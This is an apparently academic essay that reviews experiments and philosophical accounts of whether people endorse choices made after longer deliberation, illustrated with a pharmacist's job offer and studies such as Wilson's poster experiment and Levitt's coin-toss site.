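# Do People Endorse the Choices They Make After Deliberating Longer?

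## What counts as thinking longer, and as endorsing a choice

A drug company offers a hospital pharmacist a job with better pay and a longer commute. She would turn it down if she had to answer tonight, but accept it if she had a week to decide. People often choose differently when they have more time, more information or a chance to revise. Whether they later endorse the changed choice is a separate question that is harder to study.

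Deliberation is one person's thinking about a choice before making or revising it. Group deliberation, in which several people talk a choice over, is a different subject. The pharmacist's first choice is no, and her considered choice is yes. Endorsement is a person's approval of a choice as the one that should stand. Whether people endorse their considered choices matters to a legislator who makes gun buyers wait before they collect a gun, and to the designer of an AI assistant that might act on an extrapolated preference, which is a prediction of what its user would want after more thought or information.

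### Four things that studies call deliberation

Thinking longer can simply mean having more time before choosing. In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016) asked 122 online workers to divide a set of tasks between two one-hour work periods. Putting tasks off usually meant doing more of them in total. Some workers chose as soon as they had read the terms, while others had to wait an hour after reading them. Nobody told the workers who waited how to use the hour, so the treatment included both the extra time and whatever they did with it. Because online workers could have asked a friend during the wait, the researchers ran a second experiment in a laboratory where participants could not communicate.

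She may instead write out why she likes or dislikes each job. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous pictures. About half the students wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster. The rest wrote about their degree subject and career plans. All of them then rated the posters and took one home. Both groups spent the interval writing, so they differed in what they wrote about, not in how long they waited.

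Or she may phone a former employee and learn that the hours are worse than the advertisement suggested. She now believes something different about the job, so she may change her answer even if she still wants the same things from a job. Medical decision aids also work partly by providing new information. Shepherd (2022), in *(Re)Conceptualising 'good' proxy decision-making for research*, a review of decisions that people make on behalf of patients who cannot consent, says such aids explain the problem, give evidence about each option, and help patients work out how much each consequence matters to them. A trial of a decision aid therefore mixes new information with something closer to analysing one's reasons.

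New facts do not always change what people do, either. For *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) ran a website for people who were stuck on a decision and showed each visitor a randomly chosen fact about it. People thinking of quitting a job read either that job openings had risen by nearly 70% since 2009, or that workers who dislike their jobs report lower wellbeing than the unemployed. Across the site's questions, which fact people saw had no statistically significant effect on what they did.

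Finally, someone may show the pharmacist that her choices clash. Suppose she prefers the company job to her present post because of the pay, her present post to a teaching post because of her colleagues, and the teaching post to the company job because of the hours. Her preferences break the rule that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C. Decision theorists call consistency rules like this one axioms of rational choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which such rules they wanted their choices to follow, and then had them choose among lotteries. People whose choices broke a rule they wanted to follow could change the choices, drop the rule, or leave the clash as it was. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used a similar procedure with hypothetical retirement investments.

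*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments that test whether people break the rules by mistake or on purpose, and their procedures differ. Nielsen and Rehbeck teach the rule in the abstract first, while other researchers confront people directly. The order could matter, since someone who has just agreed to a rule may want to look consistent with it.

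A result about one kind of deliberation may therefore not hold for another. For example, if people regret choices they made after writing out their reasons, that is weak evidence that people regret choices they made after sleeping on them.

### Four ways to measure endorsement

The simplest measure is whether a person revises a choice when it is reopened. If the company lets the pharmacist withdraw until Friday and she does not, she has endorsed her yes in a weak sense. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023), in *Fast then slow*, used revision to study the attraction effect, the pull towards an option that has a similar but worse option beside it. People's fast first choices favoured that option, and they revised those choices when they had more time.

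A researcher can also check later whether the person has kept the new choice. Wilson's team phoned the students about 25 days after the experiment and asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it, and whether they would keep it over the summer. To confirm that they still had it, the caller asked them to read out the manufacturer's name from the bottom edge. If deliberation changed a student's taste and she later goes back to her original one, that is a reversion. Leaving a job is much harder than throwing away a poster, though, so people may keep a job they no longer approve of having taken.

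Most people would think of measuring later satisfaction or regret. The same caller asked the students how much they now liked their poster and what price they would want for it. Shepherd separates three kinds of regret. The pharmacist might feel process regret (she should have asked more questions), option regret (she wishes she had chosen the other job) or outcome regret (things turned out worse than they would have otherwise). If a rival buys the company and closes her department, she may well feel outcome regret without thinking that she decided badly. Low regret doesn't prove much by itself either, since Shepherd notes that it may rest on a false hope.

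The remaining measure is a direct judgement, in which the researcher shows the person both answers and asks which should count. Levitt came close by asking people two months later whether they had made the correct decision and whether they would decide the same way again. Such questions fit the definition of endorsement best. But the person has lived with only one of the options and may have convinced herself afterwards that she preferred it, a form of rationalisation that Lee and Holyoak (2023) discuss.

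These measures can easily disagree. A year later, the pharmacist has let the Friday deadline pass and still works for the company, partly because the hospital has filled her old post. She misses her patients and rates her satisfaction at four out of ten. When asked which answer should count, she picks the yes, because the salary pays for her mother's care and she knew what she was giving up. A researcher who measured only satisfaction would conclude that she does not endorse her considered choice, while any of the other three measures would lead to the opposite conclusion.

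Real participants can also endorse a choice by one measure and not by another. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, taught students to print their own photographs and then asked each to give up one of two prints. Only some students were allowed to swap prints during the next few days. They came to like the print they had kept less than the other students liked theirs, yet only one of them asked to swap. Nearly all of them therefore endorsed their choice if endorsement means not asking to change it, even though they liked it less than the students who couldn't swap. The analysis covered just 25 students, but it raises the possibility that measuring endorsement by offering a chance to revise may itself lower approval. In Levitt's much larger sample, happiness at two months had a correlation of only 0.18 with the belief that one had decided correctly.

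### Why a study needs people who chose quickly

*Doing Better But Feeling Worse* (Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, 2006) followed students through a year of looking for work. Students with a strong tendency to seek the best possible option found jobs with starting salaries 20% higher than students with a weak tendency, but were less satisfied with those jobs. The long search may have made them less satisfied, or such people may be harder to please however they choose. Nobody assigned the students to search more or less, so the study cannot separate the two explanations.

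People who ask for a week to consider a job offer probably face closer decisions, or fear mistakes more, than people who answer immediately, so a difference in their later satisfaction may not come from the extra time. If a researcher follows only those who took the week, any change in their satisfaction may be one that anyone would experience after a year in a new job. Researchers can address both problems by randomly assigning people to choose quickly or to deliberate, then asking both groups the same questions at the same later date.

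Levitt's results illustrate how much this can matter. Visitors to the site tossed a virtual coin, and heads usually meant "make the change". Two months later, people who had made a change were 0.45 points happier on a ten-point scale than people who had not. When Levitt counted only the changes that the coin had brought about, the estimate fell to 0.04 points.

Some experiments need more than one comparison group. In the experiment by Imas and colleagues, workers who waited an hour before choosing also did their tasks an hour later than those who chose immediately, and might have chosen differently for that reason alone. The researchers therefore added a group that waited the hour without knowing what choice was coming. This group chose much as the immediate choosers did, which suggests that the first group chose differently because they had thought about the choice.

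Comparison groups have a drawback too, because the researcher sees only one choice from each person. Wilson's team found that people who wrote down reasons were more likely to take a humorous poster, but couldn't tell which of them would otherwise have taken a painting.

### Approval per changed choice

Some arithmetic gets round this. Suppose a researcher finds 200 people with offers like the pharmacist's and assigns 100 at random to answer tonight and 100 to answer next week. A year later, everyone rates their approval of the answer they gave from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented:

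| | Answer tonight | Answer next week | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who accept, out of 100 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Average approval a year later | 60 | 64 | 4 |

Four points looks like very little. But 80 of the 100 people who took the week would have given the same answer on the night. If the week did nothing to their approval, the whole gain came from the 20 whose answer changed, and to lift the average of 100 people by 4 points those 20 must have gained 20 points each:

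approval per changed choice = 4 ÷ 0.20 = 20 points

Economists call this the Wald estimator. Levitt used a version of it, with the coin in place of the week's thought. Among people wondering whether to quit their job, heads raised the share who had quit by 7 percentage points at six months, and the estimated gain in happiness per changed choice was 5.2 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 2.3. Because the estimator divides by the shift in choices, a small shift magnifies noise. On the question "Should I move?", the coin had shifted the share of movers by only 0.4 percentage points at two months, and the estimate was 56 points, which is impossible on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 451. If deliberation hardly changes anyone's choice, researchers can learn almost nothing about whether the changed choices were better.

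The answer also depends on which measure is used. Across all the decisions Levitt analysed, making a change had almost no effect on happiness at two months, but it strengthened people's belief that they had decided correctly, by about a third of the full scale.

The calculation assumes that deliberating affects approval only by changing the choice. A coin toss comes fairly close to meeting this assumption, since nobody learns anything about a job from a coin, but a week of thought may not. Suppose everyone who took the week feels 4 points better about their answer merely because they know they were careful, and the people who changed their minds gained nothing further. The averages are again 60 and 64, so the division again gives 20 points, even though changing their minds did not raise anyone's approval.

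Deliberating can also lower approval. Carmon, Wertenbroch and Zeelenberg (2003), in *Option Attachment*, argue that people who dwell on their options start to feel as if they own them, so choosing one feels like losing the other. In one scenario, two women choose a holiday in Paris over one in Rio, one after daydreaming about both for two months and the other after two days. Readers expected the woman who had daydreamed for two months to feel worse about missing Rio, and to find Rio more attractive after choosing than before. These were guesses about imaginary people, but Carmon and colleagues also report support for their theory from real choices.

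Wilson's poster study shows a hint of the same problem. Students who wrote out reasons scored 0.52 lower than the comparison group on a standardised index of later satisfaction, and the share of them who took a humorous poster was 32 percentage points higher. If changed choices accounted for the whole difference in satisfaction, the loss would be about 1.6 units per changed choice. Yet among the reason-writers, those who took a humorous poster scored only 0.35 below those who took a painting. Reason-writers who took a painting also scored 0.33 below comparison students who took one, so writing out reasons may have lowered satisfaction even with choices it didn't change. This evidence is weak, because some of these groups had six people or fewer and the students sorted themselves into them.

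The division also assumes that everyone who changes their answer changes it in the same direction, which is a bigger problem for thinking than for coins. If 30 of 100 people went from no to yes during the week and 10 went from yes to no, the share who accept rises by 20 percentage points, but 40 people changed their answer. A 4-point rise in average approval then works out at 10 points for each of them instead of 20. One partial check on the main condition is to repeat the comparison with an offer so good that nearly everyone accepts it at once. Any difference in approval there must come from the deliberating itself.

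### Three views of what deliberation does

One view is that we should respect the considered choice because the person understood better what it involved when they made it. For this reason, Nielsen and Rehbeck take the choices people make after seeing a conflict to be closer to the preferences they want to express. Wilson and colleagues hold that analysing a choice can lead people away from what they like, so that they regret what they picked when their old taste returns. A third view, which Shepherd draws from research on medical decisions, is that people construct their preferences as they gain information. If so, the pharmacist may have had no settled preference about the job on Monday night for the week's thought to uncover or distort.

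## The view that a better-considered choice is the one to respect

People sometimes want a thing only because they misunderstand it. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple, non-conscious robot built by aliens. If he knew that, he would stop caring about its happiness. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a more ordinary mistake. A woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail, so getting what she wants would not benefit her.

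Sobel still thinks that a person's good depends on her desires. Philosophers who agree can handle such cases by looking at what people would want if they understood their options better. Theories that do this are called full-information accounts, and the better-informed version of the person is often called her ideal advisor. On these accounts, the pharmacist's considered yes deserves more respect than her first no if a week's thought has brought her closer to what her ideal advisor would want for her.

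### Three accounts of the pharmacist's choice

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) bases a person's good on a plan of life, and choosing an occupation is one of his examples. The right plan for the pharmacist is the one she would choose with what he calls deliberative rationality, meaning that she knows all the relevant facts and has carefully considered the consequences. Some simple rules eliminate some plans. She should take the most effective means to her aims, prefer a plan that achieves everything another plan does and something more, and prefer the plan with the better chance of achieving the same aims. If the company job paid for her mother's care and also kept her among patients, these rules would decide the choice. But each job serves an aim that the other doesn't. She therefore has to consider what living out each plan would be like and judge how much she wants each thing, and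 Rawls doesn't think any rule can do that for her.

Because nobody has all the facts, Rawls distinguishes two standards of rationality. A person's plan is objectively rational if she would choose it with full information, and subjectively rational if she does the best she can with the information she has. If she accepts a job and then loses it in a takeover that nobody foresaw, her choice may have been only subjectively rational, but she has no reason to reproach herself. Rawls wants people to choose so that they can affirm the choice at every later age, however it works out, which comes close to making endorsement the goal of deliberation. But he denies that a lack of regret proves a plan rational, because the person may never have considered a much better one.

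He thinks people should deliberate only until the likely benefit of improving the plan is just worth the time and effort. Other things equal, they should also keep their options open until the facts are clear, which favours asking the company for a week. But if she was unlikely to learn anything in that week, answering on Monday night would have been rational. On this account, a considered choice gets its authority from what the extra thought could add, so a long deliberation that added nothing would not give the choice any authority.

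The moral philosopher Richard Brandt examined single desires instead of whole plans. He considered a desire rational if it would survive or result from a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, which Sennett describes in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*. A person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment. She has to do this without praise, rewards, relaxation exercises or deference to anyone's prestige, since any of these could bring in somebody else's values.

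Suppose the pharmacist said no on Monday partly because she finds working for a drug company distasteful in itself. She picked up the distaste from her father, who judged the whole industry by one pushy salesman. Brandt thought people often go wrong by generalising from untypical cases like this. During the week, the pharmacist reminds herself several times where the feeling came from and pictures what her colleagues would do all day. If the distaste fades, it was irrational and her yes is better founded. If it stays however often she does this, it counts as rational and gives her a reason to say no.

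Sennett objects that the procedure counts too many desires as rational. An alcoholic who has lost his job, his family and his friends may understand exactly what drink has done to him and crave it as much as before. Brandt accepted this consequence, writing that desires learned too early and too firmly to shift "qualify as rational". He could add that the drinker may still decide against the craving after weighing it against everything else he wants. Sennett suggests dividing desires into three kinds: irrational ones, which information destroys; rational ones, which it creates or strengthens; and those it leaves unchanged, which are neither. The alcoholic's craving is of the third kind. If Sennett is right, the fact that a first choice survives a week's thought is not in itself a reason to give it more respect.

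Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), introduces an advisor through the example of Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach who craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. His advisor, Lonnie-Plus, has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances, and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. The pharmacist's counterpart, Pharmacist-Plus, knows how the commute will feel in February, how long her mother will need care and how much she will miss her patients. Railton would ask Pharmacist-Plus what she would want to want if she were back in the pharmacist's actual position.

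The question is roundabout because Pharmacist-Plus, who already knows everything, has no wish to phone a former employee but could well want the pharmacist to make the call. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the advisor also cannot reasonably want the pharmacist to want something that it would be irrational for the pharmacist to want, so her advice is limited to the information she could reliably convey. If Pharmacist-Plus knows that the company will thrive, but nobody could give the pharmacist good grounds to believe it, that knowledge may not help decide what the pharmacist should want.

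### Gilboa's test and Sunstein's standard

Because researchers cannot interview Pharmacist-Plus, economists have tended to ask the actual person, after explaining something to her. Itzhak Gilboa, a decision theorist, proposed that behaviour is irrational for a person if she would want to change it after someone explained its logic to her. By his definition, if she understands the analysis and carries on without embarrassment, her behaviour is rational for her, even if textbooks recommend otherwise.

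Suppose a friend points out that the pharmacist's preferences among the company job, her present post and teaching are circular. If she is embarrassed and revises one of them, the circle was a mistake by her own standards. If she replies that pay, colleagues and hours are different considerations and that she is happy with all three preferences, Gilboa would not call her irrational. The statistician Leonard Savage in effect applied this test to himself when he reversed a choice that violated one of his own axioms and called the original choice an error.

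A great advantage of Gilboa's test is that researchers can run it. It also makes the person herself the judge, so whether a choice is a mistake depends partly on whether she endorses it. But her reaction may have little to do with the merits of the rule. A person who never understood the explanation will stick to her choice, and she will count as rational. Another may change her mind because the explanation came from an expert. Researchers therefore have to check that people understood the argument, and it would help to see how they respond to an equally good argument for the other side.

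The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler defend nudges, which change how options are presented without removing any. They think a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". A rule that gave every job applicant a week to withdraw would meet this standard if the applicants it affected thought they had gained from it. For Sunstein, whether people think they gained is a question for evidence, and he does not appeal to the philosopher's ideal advisor to answer it.

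The standard doesn't specify when people should judge. In a later article, Sunstein says that it is easiest to apply when people had a clear preference beforehand and the nudge helps them act on it. It can also apply when someone wants help with self-control, such as a smoker who wants to quit. But sometimes people would be content with either result, or the nudge itself shapes their preferences. If the pharmacist would have approved of whichever job she took, her approval of the company job can't show that the extra week made her better off. The economist Robert Sugden goes further and doubts that people have settled preferences beneath their mistakes.

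### Whether one person could compare all her possible lives

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that full-information accounts are unworkable, though he later defended them against another objection. The advisor may have to live a life to know what it would be like from the inside, and there are many lives to try. In *Against utilitarianism*, the writer gwern's outline of the argument, the advisor might live the lives one after another and either remember them all or forget each one before starting the next.

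If Pharmacist-Plus remembers the other lives she has lived, she cannot have some experiences as she would have had them without those memories. Sobel's example is a first kiss, since someone who remembers many kisses cannot find out what another would have been like as her first. If she instead forgets each life before living the next, her verdicts may conflict. She might rate life at the company highest after twenty years there, because she has come to love running large projects, and life at the hospital highest after twenty years there, because she has come to care more about her patients. Someone would have to combine the two verdicts, and it is not clear what would make one way of combining them correct.

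Connie Rosati raised a related difficulty in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is easy because the person tasting them stays the same. But a person has to develop certain feelings to appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, and suppress them to appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own from which to prefer either. Rosati also doubts that the pharmacist would have reason to listen to such an advisor. Someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself who loves chocolate would like her to.

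Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers the worry about listening by counting a person's ideals among her motivations. The pharmacist may lack sympathy and still want to become more sympathetic, so the sympathetic advisor's advice bears on something she cares about. As for comparing lives, Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine. Many comparisons are also easy, even if others are impossible. One reader of gwern's outline pointed out that anyone can rank a day spent with a good book above a day of being beaten up by angry baboons.

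The most useful reply is to assume a less perfect advisor. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments count against an advisor who knows everything about the person's options, but not against one who knows everything the person is capable of knowing. Gwern similarly suggests dropping the assumption that the advisor never errs, and thinks this would matter for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more. The weaker assumption suits the question about deliberation well enough, since a week of thought wouldn't turn the pharmacist into Pharmacist-Plus. But it doesn't solve the problem that a life can change the person who lives it. Rawls himself says that an occupation gives people new wants. If twenty years in either job would make the pharmacist glad she had chosen it, being glad later is poor evidence that she chose the better one.

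### Whether there is one correct way to present the facts

Brandt wanted people to have the facts vividly in mind. David Velleman, in a 1988 article on Brandt's definition of "good", replied that people can think of the same facts in many ways, and that the way they do so can change what they want. The pharmacist can think of her new commute as an extra hour and a half a day or as about 330 hours a year, or she can picture herself on a crowded platform in the rain. All three are accurate. If only the first leaves her willing to take the job, there may be no single answer to what she would want with the facts vividly in mind.

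Sobel's later paper provides the basis for a reply. He thinks the point of informing people is to give them an accurate forecast, emotional as well as intellectual, of what an option would be like for them. By that standard, the best presentation is the one that leaves her least surprised by the commute once she lives with it. A picture of the worst morning of the winter is vivid, but it gives a false impression of the other 219 working days. The figure of 330 hours may be just as misleading if it makes her imagine one enormous journey.

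Two presentations may still be equally accurate and lead to opposite choices. Another reader of gwern's outline suggests that in such cases neither option is better for the person. An account of someone's good does not have to rank every pair of jobs, just as a definition of baldness does not have to classify every head. This seems right, but it narrows the view, because a considered choice then has a special claim to respect only if the person would have reached it from other fair presentations of the same facts. A researcher can test that by giving people the same information in different forms and seeing whether their considered choices agree.

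### Why a better-informed desire should count for more

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) attacks full-information accounts by comparing desires to a watch. If the pharmacist's watch runs slow, she has a good reason to change the battery, because there is a correct time and the watch is not showing it. If the time were simply whatever her watch displayed, a new battery could not make the reading more correct. Full-information accounts hold that a person's desires make things good for her rather than detect what was already good, so they cannot justify improving her desires in the way she can justify changing the battery. Enoch suspects that philosophers improve the desires because actual desires give implausible answers, as in the case of the high-school sweetheart. To him, this looks like adjusting the theory to deliver answers they had already accepted on other grounds.

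He allows one exception, for philosophers who propose to revise the ordinary idea of value instead of describing it. Sobel points out that several prominent defenders of the view, including Brandt and Railton, had offered their accounts as revisions of this kind. But Sobel's main reply does not depend on this. He agrees that there is something for the better-informed person to get right, but says it is a fact about what the option is like, not about its value. If the pharmacist wants the company job because she imagines a quiet laboratory, and the job is really done by telephone in a noisy office, then in a sense she does not want that job, but a different one that nobody has offered her.

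Sobel compares this with a careful ice cream tasting. The organisers vary the order of the flavours and have people cleanse their palates between them, so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't affect how anyone judges the first flavour. They can do this without any idea which flavour each taster ought to prefer. Enoch maintains in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that the problem remains.

Sobel's reply is more convincing for some kinds of deliberation than for others. If the pharmacist changes her answer because a former employee told her what the work is like, her new answer fits the job better than the old one. Waiting a week helps only if she uses the time to imagine the job more accurately. When her friend shows her that her preferences run in a circle, she learns about her preferences but not about the jobs. Anyone defending a choice she changed for that reason has to argue, as Gilboa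 would, that she accepts the rule against circles, rather than that she understands the options better.

### What the view needs to be true of real deliberation

Rawls, Brandt and Railton describe people who know a great deal. After a week the pharmacist knows only a little more than she did on Monday, and a little more knowledge can move her further from the choice she would make if she knew all the facts. Suppose the former employee tells her, truthfully, that the hours are long, and she turns the job down. She would have taken it if she had also learned that the company would hire two more people in the spring. So even if the philosophers are right about the ideal advisor, we would still need evidence that ordinary deliberation usually brings people closer to the advisor's answer.

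A better-considered choice is the one to respect only if the changes people make after deliberating longer are corrections. The changes should follow from facts people have learned or errors they have noticed, and people should be able to recognise them as corrections. If an irrelevant explanation changed as many minds as a relevant one, or if people moved towards whichever argument they had heard last, suggestion would account for the changes better than correction.

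The changes also have to last, at least while people remember what changed their minds. Suppose the pharmacist's distaste for drug companies comes back within a month. If she has forgotten about her father and the salesman, we learn little from her reversion, since Brandt's procedure might remove the distaste again. If she remembers them and still feels the distaste, it has persisted despite the information, and her first choice may have reflected her wants more accurately than her considered one did. Researchers who find reversion in a follow-up study therefore need to ask what people still remember.

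Finally, people have to approve of their changed choices, and approve of them more than they would have approved of their first ones. Satisfaction scores alone won't show this. A better test would be to ask people who understand both answers to judge them directly, though asking might affect the result. Railton warned that merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to change them, and that anyone measuring what is good for a person needs a theory of this interference.

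## The view that analysing a choice can lead people away from what they like

Railton worried that asking people about their preferences might disturb what he wanted to measure. The psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues think this disturbance can also make decisions worse. They argue that people who search for the reasons behind a preference sometimes talk themselves out of it, choose something else, and regret the choice when the old preference returns. If that is common, some choices made after deliberation deserve less respect than the first choices they replaced.

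Wilson and colleagues question the old advice to analyse a choice before making it. In 1772, when the scientist Joseph Priestley was deciding whether to leave Leeds and become Lord Shelburne's librarian, Benjamin Franklin told him to divide a sheet of paper into two columns, add points for and against over three or four days, and see where the balance lay. Priestley deliberated for almost six months and took the job. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks tell this story in the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, where they argue that hard decisions require conscious thought. Wilson and colleagues quote another remark of Franklin's, that a reasonable creature can find or make a reason for anything it has a mind to do. People do this, and someone who did it while listing reasons would fill the page with support for the option they already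 favoured. But analysis can lead them away from that option when the reasons that come to mind support the other one.

### How reasons can change a preference

Suppose a woman likes a Monet painting of a haystack at first sight. When she tries to explain why, she finds the feeling hard to put into words, but she can easily say that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a dull subject. She concludes that she doesn't like the painting much.

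Wilson and colleagues explain this by supposing that people weigh the features of a thing without quite knowing how, and usually in a way that suits them. Someone who searches for reasons gives more weight to features that are easy to mention and sound like plausible reasons, and overlooks some of the features that produced her original feeling. Her attitude then shifts to fit those reasons. Once she stops thinking about reasons, she goes back to her usual way of weighing the features, which restores her old attitude.

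Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. A student's liking for a poster depends on its mood, which she can't describe, and its joke, which she can. The Monet scores 9 for mood and 1 for its joke, and a photograph of a cat scores 3 and 9. She ordinarily gives mood 70% of the weight, but writing down reasons cuts that to 40%:

| | Liking with her usual weights | Liking just after writing reasons |
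|---|---|---|
| Monet | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Cat | 4.8 | 6.6 |

She takes the cat poster home because she rates it 6.6. Three weeks later her usual weights have returned, and she rates the cat only 4.8, whereas she would have rated the Monet 6.6. Suppose a friend with the same tastes also writes out her reasons, but her weight on mood falls only to 60%. The friend still prefers the Monet, by 5.8 to 5.4, and takes it. When her usual weights return, she rates it 6.6, the same as if she had never written anything. On this theory, writing out reasons should cause later dissatisfaction only among people whose choice it changed.

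The theory assumes that people's usual weights serve them well, and that people cannot report those weights accurately. The second assumption now looks too strong as a general claim. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards each person reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained that person's choices. The correlation for each person averaged 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. People also described their own weights more accurately than did observers who had seen all their choices, so they weren't just inferring their weights from what they had chosen.

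In these experiments, however, the researchers supplied the features in words, so nobody had to turn a vague impression into a list. Wilson and colleagues think people go wrong at that step. When the choices were between real films, described by qualities such as plot and dialogue, the average correlation fell to 0.57. People also gave their reports after choosing, so the reports could not have changed the choices. The pharmacist can probably say fairly accurately how much the salary and the commute matter to her, but it is less clear whether she can say what she likes about her mornings at the hospital.

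### Strawberry jam and psychology courses

In an earlier test of the idea, *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 college students to taste five strawberry jams that trained food experts had rated from good to bad. Some students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their degree subject. The ratings of the students who wrote about their degree agreed quite well with the experts', with a correlation of 0.55. Among the students who had analysed the jams, the correlation was 0.11, which is close to no agreement.

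Newell and Shanks raise two doubts about how the experiment produced this result. The students who gave reasons may have made their ratings match those reasons because they expected the researchers to compare the two. Most of them also tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they were partly explaining memories. In an early version of the experiment, five students wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and they agreed with the experts more closely. This is only weak evidence because the group was so small.

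A bigger problem is that agreement with experts is a weak test of whether a preference is good. A student who likes the jam that the experts rank last will enjoy her breakfast more with that jam than with their favourite. The drop from 0.55 to 0.11 is good evidence that writing reasons changed how the students ranked the jams, but poor evidence that the new rankings were worse for them. Wilson and colleagues concede in their later paper that they would have no grounds for criticism as long as people were happy with what they chose.

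In a second study, Wilson and Schooler gave 243 students information about psychology courses they could take. The experts were students who had already taken the courses. They provide a better standard than the professional tasters in the jam study because they were more like the people making the choice. But their opinions were still averaged, and a student with unusual tastes, such as a love of statistics, may be right to ignore the average.

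According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, *Thinking Too Much*, three groups of students were given information about nine courses. One group only read the information, another wrote reasons for and against taking each course, and a third rated whether each piece of information made them more or less likely to enrol. Both kinds of analysis made students less likely to register for the courses that earlier students had recommended. But the effect was weaker for writing reasons than for rating everything, and the stated preferences of students who wrote reasons did not differ significantly from those of students who only read.

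The larger effect also seems to have had a different cause. Wilson and Schooler think that students who rated every detail came to see the courses as more alike because they gave trivial details nearly as much attention as important ones. The pharmacist could make the same mistake if the list were long enough, by letting the free parking and the subsidised canteen count almost as much as the salary. The course study therefore gives some support to the idea that analysis can worsen choices, but less to the idea that people adopt whatever attitude their reasons imply. Wilson and Schooler concluded only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making".

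### The poster study

In the poster study, half the students wrote out their reasons before taking home a painting or a humorous poster. The researchers wanted to judge the choices by the students' own later satisfaction instead of by expert opinion. They also tried to remove any pressure to be consistent. They told the students that nobody would collect their reasons, and the experimenter dropped the sheets in a waste bin before the students rated the posters. She then left the room while each student picked a rolled-up poster from a set of bins, with only its blank side showing. The researchers worked out who had taken what by counting the posters that were left. Newell and Shanks's worry about students trying to look consistent therefore applies less to this study than to the jam study.

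Writing reasons clearly affected what the students liked. On a nine-point scale, the comparison students rated the Monet 7.5 on average and a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon 3.9. The students who had written reasons rated them 6.6 and 6.2. They were also less likely to take a painting; 14 of the 22 did (64%), against 20 of the 21 comparison students (95%).

The reasons students wrote fit the theory. On average, they gave about twice as many reasons for liking a humorous poster as for disliking it (1.95 against 0.92), while the numbers for the paintings were closer (1.59 against 1.20). An assistant scored how favourable each student's reasons were to each poster, and these scores had an average correlation of 0.93 with the student's later ratings. Since the comparison students strongly preferred the paintings, the reasons that came most easily to mind probably did not explain most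 students' first reactions.

The person who later called the students didn't know which group each one belonged to, and reached 40 of the 43. The average delay of 25 days leaves out the first four students in each group, who had chosen from a different set of humorous posters and waited about 188 days for the call. Wilson and colleagues got nearly the same result with and without these eight. Students who wrote reasons had satisfaction ratings 0.52 lower than the other group's, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in fifty if writing reasons had no effect.

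Wilson and colleagues also considered whether the reason-writers had liked their posters less from the start, but before choosing, these students rated the poster they later took slightly higher than the comparison students rated theirs. Nor had writing reasons left them with similar, lukewarm opinions of all five posters, since the gap between their highest and lowest ratings was about the same as in the other group. Whatever made them less satisfied happened after they left the laboratory and was strong enough to outweigh people's usual tendency to like something more once they have chosen it.

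### Whether the changed choices caused the dissatisfaction

The usual reading of the study is that writing reasons led students to take humorous posters, and that they regretted this when their old taste returned. The later satisfaction scores do not support that reading very well once they are split by what people took:

| | Comparison students | Students who wrote reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Took a painting | 0.23 (19 people) | −0.10 (14 people) |
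| Took a humorous poster | −0.17 (1 person) | −0.45 (6 people) |

The students who wrote reasons and still took a painting were not as happy as the comparison students who took one, which the theory alone does not explain.

The changed choices could explain about a fifth of the gap in satisfaction between the two groups. That gap is about 0.42 in these figures, smaller than the 0.52 between the groups' main scores, apparently because the split figures give equal weight to each of the five questions. Among the students whom the caller reached, 95% of the comparison group had taken a painting and 70% of the reason-writers had, a difference of 25 percentage points. Satisfaction differed by 0.35 between reason-writers with a painting and those with a humorous poster. If the type of poster caused that whole difference, the changed choices account for 0.25 × 0.35, or about 0.09, of the gap. The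 rest comes from reason-writers being less satisfied than comparison students with the same kind of poster.

Wilson and colleagues emphasise that, as they had predicted, the least satisfied students were those who wrote reasons and took a humorous poster. But they found no significant interaction, meaning no reliable sign that writing reasons lowered satisfaction more among students who took a humorous poster than among those who took a painting. The test had little chance of detecting one because it included only one comparison student who took a humorous poster. The caller also never reached two of the eight students who wrote reasons and took a humorous poster.

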